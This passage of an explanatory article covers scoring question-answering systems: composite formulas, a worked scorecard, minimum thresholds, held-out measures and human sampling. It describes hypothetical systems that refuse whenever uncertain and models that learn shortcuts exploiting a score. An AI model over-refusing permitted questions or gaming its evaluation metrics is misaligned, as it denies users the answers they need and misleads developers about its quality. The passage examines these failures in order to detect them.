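The result doesn't rule out a modest relationship, because the faithfulness scores were noisy. Each configuration answered only 56 questions in the faithfulness test, and GPT-5.1 both wrote and judged the answers. When Claude Opus 4.7 scored a sample of the answers, its scores correlated only moderately with GPT-5.1's (r = 0.44).

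Levy and colleagues also compared four complete systems and combined three qualities by multiplying them:

score = retrieval · faithfulness · (1 − seconds / 30)

| System | Retrieval | Faithfulness | Seconds per answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.860 | 0.739 | 5.3 | 0.523 |
| Balanced | 0.840 | 0.911 | 12.3 | 0.453 |
| Max-Reliable | 0.804 | 0.916 | 14.2 | 0.389 |
| Speed | 0.541 | 0.524 | 0.7 | 0.277 |

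The standard system wins because the formula penalises slow answers heavily. If the time limit in the formula were 60 seconds instead of 30, the balanced system would win by 0.61 to 0.58. A lawyer would probably wait seven more seconds for a large gain in faithfulness, while a customer in a live chat might not. The formula therefore includes a judgement about how long users will wait, even though it has no explicit weights.

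### A worked scorecard

Suppose a company tests three systems on questions that its documents can answer. One mostly copies passages, one refuses whenever it is at all uncertain, and one combines passages in its own words. The company averages faithfulness over the answers each system gives, and completeness over all the questions, counting a refusal as zero.

| System | Faithfulness | Completeness | False refusals | Average length | Copied share |
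|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing | 0.99 | 0.48 | 40% | 70 words | 30% |
| Copying | 0.98 | 0.40 | 2% | 25 words | 95% |
| Synthesising | 0.90 | 0.75 | 5% | 80 words | 20% |

By faithfulness alone, the refusing system comes first and the synthesising system last. Now suppose the company gives faithfulness and completeness a weight of 0.4 each and the share of questions without a false refusal a weight of 0.2:

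- Refusing: 0.4 · 0.99 + 0.4 · 0.48 + 0.2 · 0.60 = 0.71
- Copying: 0.4 · 0.98 + 0.4 · 0.40 + 0.2 · 0.98 = 0.75
- Synthesising: 0.4 · 0.90 + 0.4 · 0.75 + 0.2 · 0.95 = 0.85

The order is completely reversed. The reversal doesn't depend on the exact weights, because the synthesising system stays first until the weight on faithfulness reaches about 0.74, as long as the other two weights keep the same ratio.

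Answer length and the share of copied text are not part of the total score because neither is good or bad in itself, but they are useful as warnings. If the average answer shrinks from 80 words to 25 during training, or copying jumps from 20% to 95%, someone should read the answers before trusting a higher score.

In a weighted average, a high score on one quality can offset a low score on another. Suppose the company adjusts the synthesising system so that completeness rises to 0.90 and faithfulness falls to 0.80. The average rises from 0.85 to 0.87, even though the share of unsupported claims has doubled.

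Minimums prevent this. If the company requires faithfulness of at least 0.85, completeness of at least 0.60 and no more than 10% false refusals, only the original synthesising system passes. For a clinical lookup, the company might raise the faithfulness minimum to 0.97, and then no system passes. That result is useful because choosing by the average would have selected a system unfit for the purpose.

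Minimums have drawbacks too, because a system gets no credit for exceeding one, and a tiny difference near the minimum can decide whether it passes. With 300 independent claims, a measured faithfulness of 0.90 has a 95% margin of error of about 0.03, so the test can't separate 0.84 from 0.86. A sensible compromise is to set minimums for the qualities a system would be unusable without, and rank the systems that pass by a weighted average.

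The company also needs test questions that its documents can't answer. Otherwise a system that never refuses would get a perfect score on false refusals, and nobody would see how often it invents an answer.

### A longer scorecard is still a proxy

Five measures can still mislead, just as one can. A model could learn to write answers that mention every listed point, copy a moderate amount and still explain things badly. The scorecard also leaves out qualities nobody thought to list, such as whether advice suits the reader's circumstances.

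The objection is correct, but scoring more qualities still rules out the easiest shortcuts. For example, a 14-word copied answer no longer scores well if completeness counts. Developers can reduce the remaining risk in three ways, though none removes it entirely.

Developers can keep some measures out of training altogether. For example, they might train with one checker and evaluate with another, or use completeness only for evaluation. Keeping test questions private is not enough. FACTS keeps about half of its grounding prompts private, which stops models from learning those answers, but a model could still learn habits that earn high scores from the judges on any question.

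A held-out measure also loses its value if developers use it repeatedly to choose between versions. If 20 versions are equally good and the measure has a standard error of 1.7 points, the highest-scoring version will look about three points better than it is. A final test that nobody has used for selection avoids this error.

People can also read samples of the answers. A random sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one answer with a fault that affects 5% of them. For a fault that affects 1%, the sample needs to be about 300. It also helps to read the highest-scoring answers, because shortcuts that exploit the score will be concentrated there.

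These readers need to open the sources and know the subject, unlike most preference voters. They should also avoid relying on a model's explanation of why an answer is right. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared three aids for checking information that a model had extracted from documents: the full source text, retrieved passages and a language model's explanations. People given the explanations checked quickly but were less likely to detect errors.

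Finally, developers can revise a measure when models learn to exploit it, for example by adding a test for sentences that contain no useful information. Human readers are the most likely to notice when a measure needs revising.

Revising a measure makes old and new scores hard to compare. The best grounding score on FACTS was 83.6 in December 2024 and 74.2 a year later, although the prompts were the same and the models were newer. The new judges were probably stricter. A team that changes a measure should therefore rescore its old systems and explain the reason for the change.
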